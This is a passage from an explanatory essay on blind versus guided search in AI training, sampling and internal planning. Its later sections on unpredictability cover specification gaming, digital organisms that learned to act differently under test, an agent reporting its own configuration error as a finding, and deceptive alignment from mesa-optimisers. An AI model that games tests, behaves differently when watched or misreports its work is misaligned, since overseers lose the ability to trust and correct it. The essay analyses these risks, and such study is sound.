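Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection to Flint. If an AI system is to have ideas its developers haven't thought of, it has to do something like a search through possible ideas. Suppose developers understand every part of a system and then tell it to read a book. Afterwards, the system contains concepts they didn't put there, and it is closer to a black box found by search, with the learning algorithm doing the searching.

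Flint agreed, but distinguished the outer search that builds a system from the inner search the system runs to find explanations for what it observes and plans that achieve its goals. He wanted design to play a part in the outer search, and expected any good system to run an inner one. Byrnes replied that he spent most of his time on a proposed architecture whose learning algorithm people had written and could read. He said the safety problems, including inaccessible information, were "really really hard" even then, though he agreed that an opaque learning algorithm would make them worse.

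Byrnes is right that developers can design a learning algorithm without understanding everything it will learn, but his claim that new ideas require search is weaker. A program that fits a straight line to measurements can use the least-squares formula to calculate from the data a slope that its programmer didn't know, without trying any other slope. However, the programmer has already decided to look for a straight line. A system that has to discover what kind of pattern to look for has many more possibilities to consider, and nobody has a formula that covers them all. It will probably have to try some ideas that fail, although earlier discoveries and the data can make some ideas much more promising than others.

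Wentworth expects the two levels to arise even if nobody designs the inner one. Training on varied tasks should favour one compact, general planning procedure over many special rules, and such a procedure can call itself to solve subproblems. Whether today's networks contain such planners is an empirical question.

### Which reading survives?

The strict reading is false here too, because elimination solves a whole class of problems without any blind step. The residual reading holds in a modest form. After breaking up a problem, a solver may not know which remaining option to try first, but a dozen stores or four ways to relax a puzzle are few options. The blind part can be large when a problem is hard to break up and the solver has no other guidance, as with a silent lock with many wheels. Neither Wentworth nor Flint shows that this never happens, and Byrnes doesn't show that it must happen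 whenever a system has a new idea.

The historical reading fits many engineering recipes, which engineers learned through earlier trials, as Vaniver's example of network components suggests. But a program can derive a heuristic from the rules of a new puzzle without any earlier trials on that puzzle. A defender of Campbell can still say that people discovered the technique of relaxation by trial and error. That would explain where the technique came from, but the program still deduces the particular guidance for the new puzzle.

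## How much blind trial remains in today's AI systems?

In AI systems, researchers can often count the trials that philosophers and psychologists could only infer. Trials can happen during training, when someone draws several answers from the finished model, and inside the network as it works out a single answer. They are guided to very different degrees in these three cases.

### Calculating a direction or sampling one

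Gradient descent calculates how to change a network's settings. The blind alternative is to change them in a random direction and see whether the error falls. For a very small change, it falls about half the time, but nearly always by much less than it would with a gradient step of the same size. With 1,000 settings, only about one random direction in 1,300 achieves even a tenth of the gradient step's improvement. With a million settings, only about one in 10²¹⁸⁵ does. If we count a tenth as success, the gradient supplies over 7,000 bits of guidance in the million-setting case. Calculating it takes only a few times as long as measuring the error once.

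Evolution strategies are a compromise between the two. The program makes many copies of the network, gives each a small random change, scores them all, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well. Each change is blind, but their weighted average points roughly the right way. With n copies and d settings, a small step in that direction achieves about

√(n/(n + d))

of what a gradient step would. A thousand copies of a network with a million settings give about 3 per cent, and a million copies give about 71 per cent. The method is still useful when a program can score a network but can't calculate a gradient.

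Developers face a similar difficulty when they train language models to solve problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic checker gives each one a 1 or a 0. The score doesn't show how to correct a wrong answer, so the model has to find a right one by trial. Gradient descent then calculates how to make the successful attempts more likely.

In a widely used version called GRPO, each attempt counts only relative to the others at the same problem, so a group that all succeeds or all fails teaches the model nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

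1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99 per cent when p is 0.5, 8 per cent when p is 0.01, and 0.8 per cent when p is 0.001. Training is therefore inefficient on problems the model hardly ever solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training on problems of different difficulty, keeping the total number of attempts equal. Training on medium-difficulty problems gave all three models their best average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

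### Random restarts and continued learning

Gradient descent starts from random settings, and there is some evidence that a network needs fresh randomness to keep learning. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of tasks. The networks eventually learned new tasks hardly better than shallow networks, which have few layers. In one test, each task was to tell apart two new categories of picture, and an earlier version of the study reported that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. Many of the networks' units, the simple components that pass signals to one another, had gone dormant or become near-copies of other units.

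The remedy was continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training except that it occasionally resets a few little-used units to random values. Networks trained this way kept their ability to learn, apparently indefinitely. Dohare and colleagues concluded that sustained learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent.

The new values are blind because they are set at random, without regard to what the next task requires. But the algorithm chooses which units to reset by how little the network uses them, and gradient descent then adjusts the new values. The blind step takes few trials because almost any random values will give gradient descent something it can still adjust.

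Random resets may also be unnecessary. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) that two standard techniques, neither of which adds randomness, worked very well together in a variety of tests. One rescales the signals in each layer, and the other keeps pulling the network's settings towards zero. Dohare and colleagues also found that the problem may not arise when there are only a few tasks, and systems that finish learning before anyone uses them largely avoid it.

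### Success within k attempts

Once a model is trained, the simplest way to get more out of it is repeated sampling, which means drawing many answers to the same question and keeping one that passes a test. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of success within k attempts is

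1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For p = 0.02, this is 18 per cent with ten attempts and 87 per cent with 100.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a batch of more than k answers. Suppose a model writes ten answers and two are correct. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten, 64 include at least one correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or about 53 per cent.

These attempts meet one of the two conditions Campbell set for blindness in 1960, because later attempts are no more likely to succeed than earlier ones. They don't meet the other, because each attempt is far more likely to succeed than a blind guess. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a language model has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. If only one were correct, the difficulty, measured as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, would be about 1,660 bits. If a model succeeds once in 256 attempts, trial accounts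 for 8 of those bits. The true difficulty is lower because many differently worded answers would be correct, but blind sampling would still have no realistic chance of finding one.

Today's AI systems can need very few trials. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, reports that the model solved 88.0 per cent of the tasks in the SRE-Bench benchmark on the first attempt and 99.2 per cent within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard, four independent attempts would have left only 0.02 per cent unsolved. The actual figure was 0.8 per cent, about 40 times as high, so the failures were concentrated in a few tasks on which the model had much less guidance.

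### Does reinforcement learning find new solutions?

If a model's chance of solving a problem rises from 1 to 50 per cent during training, it gains 5.6 bits of guidance, but it could already solve the problem with enough attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning ever enables a model to solve problems that it couldn't already solve this way. They compared models before and after training, sampling as many as 1,024 answers per problem in some tests. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and questions about images.

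The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original "base" models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

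An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average solved in one attempt | 11% | 45% |
| Average solved within 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Training has given the model more guidance on A and removed all its guidance on B. The model looks much better on average, unless someone runs hundreds of attempts.

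A base model might also reach right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5 per cent of the time. For 24 of them, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. They also tested whether the trained models did worse at large k only because their answers had become too similar. Making the answers more varied helped slightly, but the trained models still did worse.

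Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, had a different effect. The distilled model beat its base model however many attempts the two were given. Distillation gives a model solutions it might never have found in reinforcement learning, where it has to come across them itself.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models and limited by them. Theory gives this view some support. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a related result that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

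However, it is hard to show that a model cannot generate a correct answer. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so no answer is impossible unless the sampling procedure cuts off the least likely tokens. Even 256 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of about 1 per cent. It is more useful to measure how rare correct answers are, which training can change by many orders of magnitude.

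*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues' conclusion. At each stage of training, it retested the model on problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others. A fall in the total number of solvable problems therefore doesn't show that the model has learned nothing new.

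Some of those problems would have become "solvable" by chance, without any training. If a model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, it has a 77 per cent chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and then a 23 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. This objection applies less to a second experiment, which trained the model only on a group of very hard problems, with no successes in eight attempts. The model's overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

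Evidence also comes from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tracked features, patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to particular kinds of text. It found 13 whose measured role in reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper interprets this as evidence that training builds some reasoning behaviour from scratch. The result is suggestive, but the features could have been present from the start at levels too weak to detect.

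The most convincing reply, to my mind an unavoidable one, is about combining skills.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it produce long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced. The arithmetic is the same as in Levin tree search. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right a fifth of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in ten million attempts, so a sample of 256 would almost certainly contain no solution. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 35 per cent of the time. That is a gain of almost 22 bits, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

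*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can enable a model to solve problems its base model cannot, here by using a curriculum, or planned sequence of problems. A good sequence lets the solver find by trial at each stage what it could not have found at the start, as Schmidhuber's simpler tasks did before the Towers of Hanoi.

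The survey still called the dispute unresolved in February 2026, and suggested that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens skills the model already has but may produce new ones near the limit of its ability. The disagreement is partly about whether a new combination of old steps counts as new, much as the argument over Campbell was partly about the word "blind". Yue and colleagues' results come from fairly small models and the training methods of the time, so they don't establish a limit on all reinforcement learning.

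### AlphaEvolve and its relatives

Evolutionary coding agents use earlier failures, which repeated sampling ignores. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, the user describes a problem and supplies a scoring function that the system cannot change. Language models propose changes to a program, the function scores the results, and the better programs become the starting point for further changes. This process has the structure of natural selection, but the "mutations" come from a model trained on a great deal of code and mathematics.

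Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system sometimes matched or improved on the best known results, and in some cases turned solutions for particular numbers into a general formula. People supplied some of the guidance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians used the system, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

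*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four openly available systems on 16 tasks, six in mathematics and ten from programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds. Together, the runs made 18,400 calls to language models and produced 10,672 different programs, or about 88 per run.

Few of these programs contributed directly to the result. In a typical mathematics run, only six successive changes separated the starting program from the best one. If about six rounds in 100 produce a change that lasts, trial and error accounts for roughly 4 bits per useful change. The estimate is rough because the failed programs may have given the model useful information. By comparison, a blind generator that altered characters at random would rarely produce a program that ran.

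The searches were also wasteful. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code the model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, often only five rounds before. Some of this may be harmless, since a line can become useful again once the rest of the program has changed. But the share of repeated lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, so the systems were probably retrying ideas they had already discarded. The no-free-lunch theorems don't count repeated trials, but in a real search they use up computation.

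The systems also most often adjusted numerical constants, although changes to the structure of the algorithm were more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues tested whether an ordinary numerical method could adjust the constants instead. It tried eight random settings of a program's constants, then used the scores to choose 16 more. On 13 of 15 programs taken from the middle of a run, those 24 trials matched or beat the best score the whole run reached. On one geometry problem, the full run reached 0.521 and the numerical method reached 0.886.

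To test how much the breakthroughs depended on luck, the researchers took 36 programs that had set a new best score and, for each, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The typical new program ran without errors and scored 76 per cent as much as the original, but it was almost never the same program. The researchers infer that the gains are broadly reproducible, but the 76 per cent figure supports a weaker conclusion because it compares total scores, not improvements. If the previous best program had already scored 95 per cent as much as the breakthrough, a replay that scored 76 per cent would be worse than that earlier program. The replays show that the model reliably writes reasonable programs, but the improvements may still depend on many attempts.

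### Ten billion billion curves

Some recent discoveries with AI have involved far more trials. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is, roughly, the number of starting points needed to generate all of its infinitely many solutions in fractions. Mathematicians have searched for curves of high rank for decades. The record was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when two mathematicians found a curve of rank at least 29. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* (September 2026) that Claude had beaten the record within days.

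By November the record rank was 32. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* cites an estimate by Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist who took part, that he and others had searched about 10¹⁹ curves. Three had a rank of at least 32, a success rate of about 3 in 10¹⁹, which leaves 61.5 bits to trial. Checking that many curves at a billion a second would take a single computer more than 300 years.

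The search looked only where high ranks were likely, so it wasn't blind. In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies found a surface that yields high-rank curves when sliced in the right way, and all the new records rely on his technique. Nobody knows what share of all elliptic curves have such high ranks, so we can't calculate how many bits of guidance the technique supplies. Starting in August, Li found several more surfaces that work about as well, which added similar guidance.

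Within a promising region, though, the searchers still had to go through an enormous number of curves. Blair Butler, who helped to find one of the three, told Quanta Magazine that settling whether ranks have a limit seems to need a "genuine new idea". The search is a good example of the residual reading, with much blind trial remaining. Not all AI mathematics involves this much blind trial. Claude found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in about 14 million tokens, far too few to list candidates on this scale.

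### Plans inside a network

A network that answers on its first attempt may still have compared alternatives internally. Researchers check for this by looking for signs of a plan in its activity. The best-studied example is a network that learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, through reinforcement learning, and nobody programmed it to search.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) shows that the network's future moves can be read from its internal activity about 50 steps ahead. This plan influenced what the network did, and it became longer and better during the first few steps of a level. At the start of some levels, the network moved back and forth without making progress, which gave it more time to compute. The researchers showed that training had rewarded this.

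*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how the plan forms. Some parts of the network represent a tendency to move in a given direction from each square, either soon or later on, and other parts extend these moves into longer paths. Weaker paths fade as stronger ones persist, so the network does consider alternatives, but it has learned which ones look promising. Showing it the opening position ten times before it moves gives it extra time to search, which modestly raises the share of levels it solves, by 4.7 per cent.

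Chess networks provide similar evidence. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they used the network's activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. This is evidence that the network looks ahead along one good line, but not that it enumerates many.

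A network can also play chess very well without a programmed search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a 270-million-parameter network to judge moves. It evaluated each legal move without looking at the opponent's replies, and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. But it had learned from about 15 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a chess program that searches extensively. The search had taken place earlier, in another program, as we would expect on the historical reading.

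These studies cover small networks and games with fixed rules. They show that training can produce internal planning and that this planning can be guided. They don't show how many alternatives a large language model evaluates before it produces a word.

### First attempts and later ones

The visible work of AI agents shows more directly how current models use trials. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its staff's work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the group expects of employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

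Relying on a first attempt is sensible when it is usually right. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of an earlier round of the tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) removed a basic chart-making task because one model now usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. On open-ended work, relying on a first attempt can let serious mistakes go unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A second trial with a higher limit would have exposed the mistake.

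More trials don't always help either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique. After adjusting for its slower training, the better result achieved 15 per cent of the improvement from a recent human-made technique. Both models spent some of their time rerunning almost identical experiments, which can improve a score by chance without improving the method. Newer models whose training data probably included the human technique still failed to match it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out a good idea, not just in finding one.

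A solver that learns from each failure needs fewer trials than one that starts afresh every time, as the clicking lock shows. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that models showed little evidence of learning from experience when they repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game. OpenAI later announced that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The first test measured improvement over repeated games, while the second measured efficiency within a new puzzle. A model could therefore explore a new puzzle with very few wasted moves and still gain little from playing a long game a second time.

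## Does search make capable agents unpredictable?

A system that needs very few trials can still surprise the people who built it. Writers on AI safety often blame search for such surprises, and they give three reasons. First, anyone who could foresee the answer would not need to search for it. Second, a search returns whatever passes the test, even if it isn't what the searcher wanted. Third, a rich enough search space may contain programs that themselves run searches, with objectives nobody chose.

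### Knowing who will win but not how

The novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* opens with him recalling that when he tried something similar, a magazine editor replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To work out everything a much cleverer character would do, an author would have to be just as clever.

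*Vinge's Principle* states that when a task is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted its moves without a machine's help.

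This argument is sound, but it rules out only exact prediction of every move. A decent amateur might predict nine moves in ten, because many moves are forced or obvious. Over a game of 40 moves, the amateur would have a 1.5 per cent chance of predicting them all, and the missed moves could be the ones that win the game. The argument also fails for noughts and crosses, where anyone can learn to play perfectly.

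People can often predict what a capable agent will achieve without predicting its moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. With 30 junctions and three choices at each, there are about 200 trillion possible sequences of turns, but to predict the arrival he needs to know only that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city.

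*Vingean uncertainty* distinguishes predicting an agent's moves from predicting the outcome, using an imaginary chess opponent called RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something you missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

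One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that this isn't mysterious, since a thermostat does the same. If you set it to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat makes the result more predictable than the steps just by measuring an error and correcting it, without any search.

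Search isn't necessary for surprising chess moves either. The network that reached a grandmaster-level rating without looking ahead is as hard for a weak player to predict as a program that examines millions of positions. Vinge's point is therefore about differences in ability, whatever produced them.

It also applies to one domain at a time. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over. An agent that can use a computer and the internet has many more options, and it is harder to list what it cannot do.

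### Whatever passes the test

We can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game because we know what he is trying to do. Similarly, someone who runs a search can predict that the result will pass the test. That prediction isn't very reassuring if the test leaves out something important.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which simulated evolution surprised the researchers running it. In most of these experiments, a computer makes random changes to a population of programs or designs, scores the results and copies the best. One such system, GenProg, repairs faulty software. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing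 that could be out of order.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used the same approach to develop software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied an enormous force. The simulator stored forces as numbers of limited size, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does. It therefore recorded a crushing force as zero and gave the solution a perfect score.

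In another experiment, Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared.

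Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and removing any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

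These cases show that a result can pass a test and still defeat its purpose. They don't show how often this happens, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and researchers have less reason to report a search that worked as planned. The surprises also didn't depend on the mutations being blind. A solver that calculated the top-scoring braking force directly would have found the same overflow, like the boy who finds the scribbles in Turner's example.

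The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this concern to AI systems that only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had argued in 2012 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which compares routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Bostrom replied in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that such a tool still has to search for its answers, and a powerful search might return a plan that meets the stated criteria in a way its users never intended. If the software also managed its own search intelligently, it might start planning how to get more computing power for the search.

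The book mentions an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary software to design a circuit. As How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* explains, they selected for an oscillating signal and expected the software to build an oscillator. Instead, it produced a radio that used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picked up a faint signal from nearby machines and amplified it.

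Bostrom's first concern follows from how searches work. Keeping a person in charge of the final step helps only if that person can recognise a bad plan. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an extreme case, in which an unconstrained search through all possible futures would eventually reach terrible ones that meet every criterion and look attractive to anyone who inspects them. Nobody has to design these futures as traps, because a large enough space already contains them. The risk depends on how much harm the candidates could do, so a route planner, which searches only through roads, is much safer than a tool that searches among all the messages it could show its user.

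Bostrom's second concern is more speculative. An ordinary route planner doesn't try to obtain more computing power, because its program doesn't include that option. The concern applies to software that can make plans about its own operation, and programmers can write a great deal of useful search software without that ability. That ability is harder to rule out when the software is produced by training.

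### When a search finds another searcher

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training would produce an inner optimiser. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish whether a system is an optimiser, because the definition depends on how the system works internally.

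Their main argument is that varied tasks make inner search worthwhile. Suppose training can supply P bits of selection in total, and the system will face N situations that each need a different response. The trained system does x bits of searching of its own in each situation, and building a system that can do this uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each one gets

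(P − f(x))/N + x

bits altogether.

Suppose each bit of inner search uses up 1,000 bits of training. With 100 situations, adding one bit of inner search takes ten bits of tuning away from each, which is a bad trade. With a million situations, it takes only a thousandth of a bit from each. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, since real situations have a lot in common and one piece of tuning can help with many of them.

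A preference for short programs also favours inner search. Listing every turn in a long maze can take more space than a program that solves mazes, so training that favours compact solutions might produce a maze solver even if it used only one maze. A penalty on running time should have the opposite effect, because it favours answers worked out during training. Inner search has no advantage on simple tasks such as noughts and crosses, where a few rules are enough for perfect play.

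The inner optimiser's objective can differ from the one its developers used in training. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. A system that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will get the same score. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, the first will go to the doors and the second to the chairs. Hubinger gave a similar example on the podcast AXRP, in which a green arrow marks the exit of every training maze but appears somewhere in the middle of later ones. He argued that researchers cannot distinguish the two kinds of system by their behaviour in training, so they have to examine the systems' internal workings or work out which kind training tends to produce.

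Such a system would be hard to predict because people would be wrong about its objective. Once they knew it was looking for red things, they could predict where it would end up, just as Yudkowsky can predict that he will arrive at the airport. When a capable system's objective is unknown, people are instead like a passenger who is sure the driver will arrive but doesn't know where.

The worst case in the paper is deceptive alignment. A system with the wrong objective might understand that its developers will change it if its behaviour reveals that objective. It would then have a reason to behave as they want during training and pursue its own objective later. Ofria's organisms showed a primitive version of this pattern without understanding anything, because selection removed the ones that copied themselves quickly during the test.

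In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had theoretical arguments but no clear examples, and said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous inner optimisers. The Sokoban network has since provided good evidence that training can produce inner search in the form of planning. But the network planned how to solve Sokoban, the task it was rewarded for, so it doesn't show how often a large system's objective would differ from the intended one.

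### How long would someone have to watch?

If behaviour in training can't reveal a system's objective, perhaps a long enough test could. MIRI's toy case, the program that must print only 1s, shows that no general rule can say how long is enough. The argument goes as follows:

1. Consider all programs of length L that print a 0 at some point. One of them takes longest to do so. Call the number of steps it takes BB(L).
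2. An observer who watches any program of length L for BB(L) steps without seeing a 0 can be certain that it will never print one. A shorter test would miss at least one bad program.
3. Suppose some computable rule T(L) always gave a time at least as long as BB(L). A computer could then decide whether any program ever prints a 0 by running it for T(L) steps.
4. The same method would show whether any program ever stops. The computer would put the program inside another one that prints 1s while the original runs and prints a 0 if it stops.
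5. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. So there is no such rule.

BB stands for Busy Beaver, a contest to find the small program that runs longest before it stops. For a standard simple computer with one to five internal states, the longest runs take 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870 steps. With six states, the longest run exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below.

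MIRI considers whether limiting the programs' running time would help, since a system might need time to think before it could deceive anyone. It concludes that this doesn't avoid the problem, because a slightly longer program can output its first 0 far later.

The proof is correct, but it assumes we need certainty about every program of a given length. If we draw a program at random, the chance that it will print its first 0 after step t falls towards zero as t increases. So for any risk we accept, some waiting time is long enough, although no algorithm can calculate that time for every level of risk.

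Engineers usually accept some risk and test a system on many separate cases. A system that fails one time in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 independent tests in a row. A clean record over 3,000 tests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, even if nobody has read the code. But the tests have to resemble the cases the system will handle later. Hubinger told AXRP that this assumption rarely holds in practice, if only because the world keeps changing after training ends.

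### Agents in the universal distribution

Paul Christiano has argued that inner optimisers could appear even in an ideal predictor that nobody has trained. The predictor uses the universal distribution, so it considers every program that fits the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in such a universe and work out that somebody elsewhere was using the universal distribution to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to produce the data that the predictor expects, until a false prediction would give them some influence.

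Their program has been right every time, so the predictor would not rule it out. If it were 20 bits shorter than the best honest explanation of the data, it would get about a million times as much weight. Nobody knows whether it would be shorter. It has to specify where in the simulated universe to read the data, which could take many bits, but an honest explanation that simulates our own universe has to do the same.

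The argument also depends on a predictor that ignores running time. A program that simulates billions of years of history to predict the next digit would be extremely slow, and any predictor that limits computation would discard it. The argument is therefore a serious objection to treating the universal distribution as a safe ideal, but only a weak reason to expect the same problem in present-day AI systems, whose training limits the computation for each answer.

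### Ordinary programs and limited subsystems

The program that defines BB(L) is the most misleading one of its length, and developers don't normally search for the most misleading program. Most useful software doesn't behave well for a trillion steps and then fail. This reply is good if a program's faults are unrelated to whether anyone is testing it, but weaker if the program may contain an inner optimiser that can recognise a test, because the failures would then tend to come after the test, possibly when they would do most damage. MIRI's mathematics doesn't show that training produces such programs, so the case for concern has to rest on Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning or on evidence from real systems.

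Developers can also read code, and MIRI accepts that this would make its toy problem easy, but it wouldn't do so for every program. For example, a short, clear program could print 1s while it works through all possible proofs from the standard axioms of set theory, and print a 0 if it finds a contradiction. Kurt Gödel's work implies that, if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove from them that this program will never print a 0. Reading code helps because developers can choose to use only programs that they know how to analyse, such as the insertion sort, whose correctness follows from a short argument. Large neural networks generally aren't programs of this kind, so researchers have to study them by experiment.

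*Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) describes an agent in which one part forms beliefs and another uses them to choose actions, so that either might try to manipulate the other. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this assumes the parts have long-term goals. Writing a good blog post is one of Shah's subgoals, for example, but Shah doesn't recheck every word or shorten every sentence as far as possible. A subgoal can come with a time limit, a restricted set of actions or a preference for normal methods.

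Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that an ordinary component often has very little power. One model nostalgebraist worked on could only choose which of several items to show a user, so even a superhuman intelligence in its place could not have done much harm. Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty unrealistic" for a belief-forming part to seize control, and thought a system was much more likely to go wrong in a random direction.

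David Manheim replied to nostalgebraist that the problem doesn't depend on how clever the component is. If the larger system can't give a component the full objective, the component will work towards something else. Manheim is right that this can happen with very simple components, as the empty list shows. But nostalgebraist's point implies that the consequences are limited. People who can't predict which items a component will choose still know that it can only choose items. This limit disappears when developers give a general-purpose agent a browser, a computer and permission to run code.

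### Reproducible, foreseeable and blind

People sometimes call a process "unpredictable" because it gives different results each time, and sometimes because nobody knows its result beforehand, but neither property is the same as being blind.

| Process | Blind? | Same result if repeated? | Who can foresee the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying lock codes in order | Yes | Yes | Anyone who knows the code |
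| Levin's universal search | Yes | Yes | Usually nobody |
| Solving a quadratic by formula | No | Yes | Anyone who does the same calculation |
| A trained chess network that always plays its top-rated move | No | Yes | Usually only someone with a copy |

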